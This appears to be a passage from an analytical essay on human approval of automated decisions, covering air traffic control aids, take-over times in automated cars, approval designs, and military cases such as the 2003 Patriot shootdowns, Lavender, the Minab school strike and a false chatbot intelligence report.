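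Avoiding terrain also suits automation unusually well. Terrain doesn't move, no pilot wants to hit it, and the remedy is nearly always to roll upright and pull up. Turning airliners automatically would be harder, because a turn that prevents one conflict can cause another.

In partly automated cars, the machine has to hand driving back to a person who may be looking at a phone. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took over in about 2.7 seconds on average. They were slower when they were holding a device and faster when the situation was urgent. Times varied widely, from about 2 to 26 seconds, when Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over with no emergency.

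These times measure when drivers take the controls, which can be well before they understand the traffic. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner but generally worse than those who had seven. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rules for cars that keep their own lane on motorways, gives drivers longer. Unless there is a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts its own emergency stop. At 130 kilometres per hour, it travels about 360 metres in that time. The car can wait for a slow driver because it can keep driving in the meantime.

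### What can replace approval of every step

The simplest way to save time is to require approval only for steps that are consequential or hard to reverse. If one in ten of the 90 hourly requests qualifies, the controller has nine to review and can spend three minutes on each with more than half the hour left over. Some of the extra time will go on catching up, because the controller has seen less of what led to each request and needs a current picture of the traffic to judge it. Sorting the requests is also difficult. A small turn that is routine in an empty sector is dangerous beside another aircraft, and a series of minor steps can add up to a major one without any of them reaching the threshold. If the aid does the sorting, its mistakes can escape review, because an aid that has overlooked an aircraft will classify a turn towards it as routine.

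With a veto window, the aid announces what it will do and proceeds unless the controller objects within a set time. The controller with the two airliners needs 55 seconds to notice, read, check and decide, so a 60-second window is just long enough, and it leaves 30 seconds to spare after the turn. A ten-second window would give the controller time to read the heading but not to check it. The controller also has to notice every announcement, which is difficult for someone busy on the radio. Because silence counts as consent, the aid cannot distinguish a controller who agrees from one who hasn't looked. When the controller is overloaded, a veto window avoids delay but lets bad actions through, whereas required approval holds up every action, good or bad, until the controller responds.

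People can also decide in advance by authorising limits within which the machine may act. A controller might let the aid turn aircraft in level flight by up to 20 degrees, as long as no storm is in the sector. The controller then does not need to follow each turn, but must know the limits and recognise when conditions are about to go outside them. Automatic safety systems in nuclear plants work this way, within limits that engineers and regulators set years ahead. The arrangement fails when the limits allow the machine to act in a situation that the people who set them did not anticipate. For example, several turns might each be acceptable alone but together send too many aircraft into the same corner of the sector.

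An aid could instead take over more work when the controller is busy and return it when traffic is light. The controller then has to keep track of who is handling which conflict, and the aid takes over when the controller has the least attention to spare for finding out what it has taken. If the aid responds too readily, it may take work, hand it back and overload the controller again within minutes. Designers have limited evidence to guide them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of people working with autonomous software or robots and concluded that research often neglects how such teams adapt.

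A second controller could in theory raise the number of reviews from 80 an hour to 160, but would help less with a single urgent decision, because the controller can't judge a heading before the aid has proposed it. The colleague could approve the three earlier steps while the first controller watches the traffic, but the 45 seconds would still pass before the heading appeared. The two would also need shared awareness of any aircraft that both affect, and each might assume the other had checked it. The DC-10 and the L-1011 nearly collided after one controller failed to tell another about a conflict. Staffing must also cover the worst hour. The NRC judges a proposed minimum crew by whether it can manage the most demanding tasks while doing everything else that needs attention. If a safety action depends on calling in more people, the time budget must include the time they take to arrive.

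The last option is to slow the machine down. This is easiest when nothing bad happens while it waits, as with an AI agent that pauses before deleting a file. Converging airliners keep moving while the machine waits, so air traffic managers have to slow the traffic instead, for instance by holding aircraft on the ground until the sector is less busy. A ship can also reduce speed to gain time. The operator still needs to understand each step, and may not use the extra time to check it. Delays also cost money, so managers will be tempted to shorten them once the system has worked well for a few months.

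### The controllers' case for staying involved

In *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations argues that the human operator should always stay in control and that technology should strengthen human abilities instead of replacing them. It rejects scales of automation that end with the operator's removal. It also opposes dividing work so that machines do the routine tasks and people handle only rare, complicated events. By that standard, asking for approval only of consequential steps is risky, since it could leave controllers with difficult decisions and little routine work to keep them ready.

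IFATCA's main argument is that designers can't build a system that never needs a person, because nobody can predict every situation that could arise. Controllers regularly improvise when traffic, weather or equipment behaves unexpectedly. Stricter procedures can reduce uncertainty, but they take away the flexibility that controllers need in heavy storms. A controller who has become passive also can't do much to help if the technology fails. IFATCA therefore concludes that "the faster things happen, the more important it is to remain in control."

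The guidance is based on principle, experience and earlier human-factors research, and does not test one design against another. A controllers' federation also has an interest in keeping controllers central. The guidance's point about surprises is still convincing, and some pilots agree. John Leahy, a former chief pilot at British Airways, told Scientific American that it is dangerous to suggest computers can do air traffic control better than people. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and flight instructor, warns that people lower their guard when they depend on automation, but he praises data messages between controllers and pilots for saving work on routine communication.

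Still, a controller who needs 130 seconds and has 120 will be late, however much depends on the decision. The controllers' federation, IFATCA, accepts this for the last seconds before a collision. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, its joint appeal with the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, calls for prompt and correct action on the system's advisories, which are decisions a machine has made without anyone's approval.

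IFATCA's idea of control does not require a person to approve every step. In its guidance, IFATCA says people may delegate authority to technology when they are confident it will help them reach their goals, and it welcomes more technology that controllers can work with. A controller who sets sensible limits for the aid, and can see when it is approaching them, may be more in control than one who approves 90 proposals an hour.

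The argument from skill also supports active work more than approval, since clicking to accept a heading is poor practice for choosing one. Another way to preserve rarely used skills is to rehearse emergencies on simulators, as nuclear operators do. This works best for emergencies that someone has anticipated, so it prepares people less well for surprises.

Accountability is a weaker reason for requiring approval at every step than it first appears. IFATCA holds that only people can be responsible, but it spreads the responsibility among operators, supervisors, designers, managers and politicians. A long list of approvals tends to concentrate responsibility on the operator, whose name is on every entry. If the designers required three approvals that could not fit in the available time, they should answer for the delay.

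The case against continuous approval is strongest when traffic is heavy, because every approval then takes attention from something else, and a delay on one conflict can use up the time for the next. The NRC says a high workload makes performance "fragile" even when operators complete every task correctly and on time, because they have little capacity to handle another complication. Approval can also become a formality, as it did for most testers of Anthropic's coding agent. But too little work is also harmful. The NRC says inattention can make operators overlook tasks in highly automated plants, so a controller is not safer with nothing to approve and nothing else to do.

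The number of steps the controller can take part in therefore depends largely on how early the work begins. Twenty minutes before the two airliners would meet, a controller in a quiet sector could confirm both flight plans, question the prediction and work with the aid to compare several remedies. Two minutes before, the controller has time to judge only one heading. In the last half-minute or so, TCAS gives the pilots instructions, and a controller who contradicts those instructions could cause the collision.

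## What has happened in military operations with a person formally in the loop?

Armed forces use decision aids under worse conditions than air traffic controllers do, because opponents hide, jam signals and shoot back. Four episodes since 2003 are well enough reported to examine step by step. In each, people could have stopped the actions that the machine's output led to. Three ended in deaths, and in the fourth US forces almost boarded a foreign ship on false grounds. Of the systems used in the three American cases, only the Patriot missile is a weapon of the kind that Directive 3000.09 now covers. The other systems supplied information to people who then decided, so they fall largely outside the rules written for autonomous weapons.

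### Patriot batteries, 2003

A Patriot battery defends an area against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them by flight path and other cues, and a crew sees the results as symbols on a screen. The crew can decide whether to fire, or can set the system to fire by itself.

On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the Iraq war, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The crew had seen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

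The British Board of Inquiry, which reported in 2004, found faults at several steps. The aircraft's transponder had probably failed, so the battery lacked identifying information. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, so it misclassified the Tornado as one. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not taught them to identify false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see what else was flying in the area. The board thought this wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also thought that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

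The crew had only a minute to decide, because a real missile would have hit by then. Nothing forced them to fire, but they had little way of knowing what the target was. A second person in the same van would have added little by confirming the shot, having seen the same symbol and the same lack of a reply. Someone with the flight schedule could have caught the error.

Ten days later another battery killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White, in an F/A-18. This time the software displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the launchers were on standby as a precaution until an officer ordered them to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. On this account, nobody decided to shoot. The standby setting had kept the crew in the loop, and an order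 that the officer apparently meant as preparation removed them from it.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews learned in training to trust the software. That made sense for the massed missile attacks the system was built for, but in Iraq there were nine missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would show about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would be wrong. Many flights passed several batteries, so there were more chances for error than this calculation includes. A crew trained on simulated attacks, in which nearly every missile symbol is a missile, has no way of knowing how often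 the symbols would be wrong in these conditions.

It is less clear what the crews noticed at the time. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people don't look at the evidence against a machine's output, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Drawing on a 2004 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings, they write that the Patriot operators complied with the system's classification although they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. That sounds like the strong form, but the strong form fits the Tornado case poorly because the British board describes a crew that generally lacked information. Knowing that a system sometimes errs is also weaker evidence than knowing that it is wrong about the object on the screen.

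### Lavender, 2023 and 2024

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, using data such as communication patterns. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and then let staff adopt its lists without examining the underlying data.

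One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly confirming that the target was a man, and called himself "a stamp of approval". Checking for a male voice would catch women the system had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or civil defence worker whose calls resembled a militant's, or a man who had been given a militant's old phone. The officers reported all of these among the system's errors. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The officers also said that the army often struck people at home, sometimes without checking again that the target was there, which could add a second error at a later stage.

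The Israeli military disputes most of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said such systems are "merely tools for analysts", who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own directives. Both sides therefore agree that a person looked at each name, but they disagree about what that review involved. The military has not released records that would settle the question, and a log of approvals alone probably could not settle it.

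*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) treats Lavender as an example of people deferring to a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues object to calling this automation bias, which they define as requiring that the operator had a reasonable chance to verify the output, and a few seconds was not enough. They would call it wrongful or malicious misuse of a decision aid.

They have a point, and it applies to the time allowed for review. The Patriot crew had a minute because what they thought was a missile was moving so fast. If the officers' account is right, their reviews took 20 seconds because the army wanted to get through so many names. An alleged junior militant asleep at home would usually still be there after an hour's review. Hour-long reviews would have required the army to assign many more analysts or approve many fewer targets. Someone who knew the error rate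 chose to do neither, and a better display for the officer at the end of the process would not have changed that choice.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, though counts differ. The US military had not officially accepted responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

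Most of what is known about the cause comes from news organisations with sources inside the government. Bloomberg published the fullest investigation in September, based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), the review blamed outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and too much trust in AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds staffing cuts. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the headline goes further than the article's findings, in which AI is one of several contributing causes.

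The AI system is Maven, which Palantir supplies and the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets. Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that the school was one of 1,000 targets struck that day in a barrage that Maven enabled. Maven's role beyond that is unsettled. It might have proposed the site as a target, in which case the error would lie partly in its analysis. It might instead have passed an old entry, which people had made years earlier, to a strike list before anyone reread it. The software would then have worked as intended on a false record.

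Both versions start with old data, so the error entered at the first step, gathering information. At least one person could see it. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported in June that nobody had acted on an analyst's note about the site. In July, according to Sgourdou's (2026) summary for HuffPost Greece, CNN reported that US personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the target database. Team situation awareness seems to have failed here much as it did in the near-collision between the DC-10 and the L-1011. An approver who saw the note or a recent photograph could have stopped the strike, but not one who saw only a target name, coordinates and an "approved" status.

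Outsiders also can't tell how long any approver spent on the school. A thousand targets in a day works out to one every 86 seconds, but each review may have taken longer, because planners usually choose fixed targets such as buildings well in advance. If the review at Minab was hurried, the likely reason is the size of the target list, as with Lavender, rather than the need to react quickly, as with the Tornado.

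The military has responded with more automation as well as tighter procedures. The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Keating reports that Palantir changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. Software is well suited to detecting that an image is ten years old, and fatigue doesn't affect it, even after 900 targets. But the check will help only if it uses newer information than the record it is checking. It may also lead approvers to review targets less carefully, if they come to assume that any target on the list has passed the check.

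### The Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed in September that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Four anonymous sources told CNN that forces planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source said the report "almost started a war".

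Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it on.

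The error therefore entered at the second step, analysis, and the formatting made it harder to see. Intelligence staff assume that an analyst has weighed the sources behind a report in the usual format. A chatbot's answer pasted into an email would have been easier to recognize, and somebody might have asked where it came from. The analyst was in the loop twice, on receiving the answer and on releasing the report, but approved it both times without catching the error.

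Later approvers could see the error only by checking the report against the intelligence it was based on. Officials did that shortly before the boarding. They had time because a cargo ship moves slowly enough that one within reach today will usually be within reach tomorrow. Their reason for checking isn't public. If the procedure for boarding a foreign ship requires someone to reread the raw intelligence, the safeguard worked as designed, though late. But the next false report may get through if this one was caught only because an official happened to be suspicious. Schuler notes that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-produced information.

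CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that its destination is also unknown. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition it depends on whether the analyst had contrary evidence available, such as a legible manifest, and nobody has said publicly that the analyst did.

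### The case for using such aids

People made the same mistakes before they had these systems. In May 1999, with no AI involved, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply agency. Their databases still had the embassy at its old address. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand but the strike went ahead. Apart from the number of dead, this is very close to what reporters describe at Minab, including the ignored warning.

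Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. But she doesn't think this excuses the aids, because AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. One of Abraham's sources on Lavender, by contrast, preferred a statistical system to the judgement of soldiers who had lost friends days earlier. Anger does distort judgement, but a statistical system can still kill more people by mistake if its errors go unexamined.

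The best evidence for benefits comes from a series of US Air Force experiments in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Military operators worked on simulated battle-management problems with or without software built by companies and Air Force engineers. The Air Force reported that in the third experiment, people without the software took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were tactically valid. The software was up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best system's options were valid.

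If those figures hold up, the aid roughly doubled the share of usable plans while cutting the time. But the comparison favors the software, because the Air Force set its top results ("up to" and "best") against a typical result for people. The outcome also depends on who judged validity and whether they knew which plans a machine had written. Earlier results in the series were more mixed. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that algorithms had produced more plans in less time, but that not all of them were viable.

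The trials also counted good plans rather than testing whether operators would stop a bad one, which is the failure that led to the deaths in Iraq and Minab. If a system is right 97 percent of the time, operators would still have to catch three invalid options in every hundred. A tactically valid plan can also target a school if the database lists the school as a barracks. The scenario's designers supplied the facts in these trials, so an error like the one behind Minab could hardly arise unless they included it deliberately.

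### Cases without a comparison

The four episodes show fairly precisely how a required approval can fail, but not how often, because armed forces don't publish how many targets approvers rejected or how many false reports someone caught before any aircraft took off. Reporters learn of the disasters and a few near misses, mostly from people who have a grievance or feel guilty. The public evidence about Patriot is firmer than the rest because two governments investigated the deaths of allied airmen and published their findings. The militaries involved in the Gaza and Minab deaths have held no comparable public inquiry.

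We also can't tell from these operations whether AI made things worse, since nobody repeated them without it. That comparison exists only in simulators. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which a checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated fire. Seventy-five percent of the pilots using an automated checklist complied, but so did 25 percent of those using a traditional one.

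Even if an aid lowered the error rate, it could still lead to more mistaken strikes, because the aids let an army attack more targets. In another invented example, a staff that selects 200 targets a day by hand and gets 2 percent wrong makes four mistaken strikes a day. With an aid that halves the error rate and lets the same staff select 1,000 targets a day, it makes ten. A commander who compares error rates will think the aid is safer, even though it puts people living near the targets in more danger.

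Armed forces could learn more without revealing secrets. They already run exercises in which staff approve simulated targets. They could add a school to the target list, with a recent photograph of it two clicks away, and count how many approvers open the photograph with and without the AI aid.
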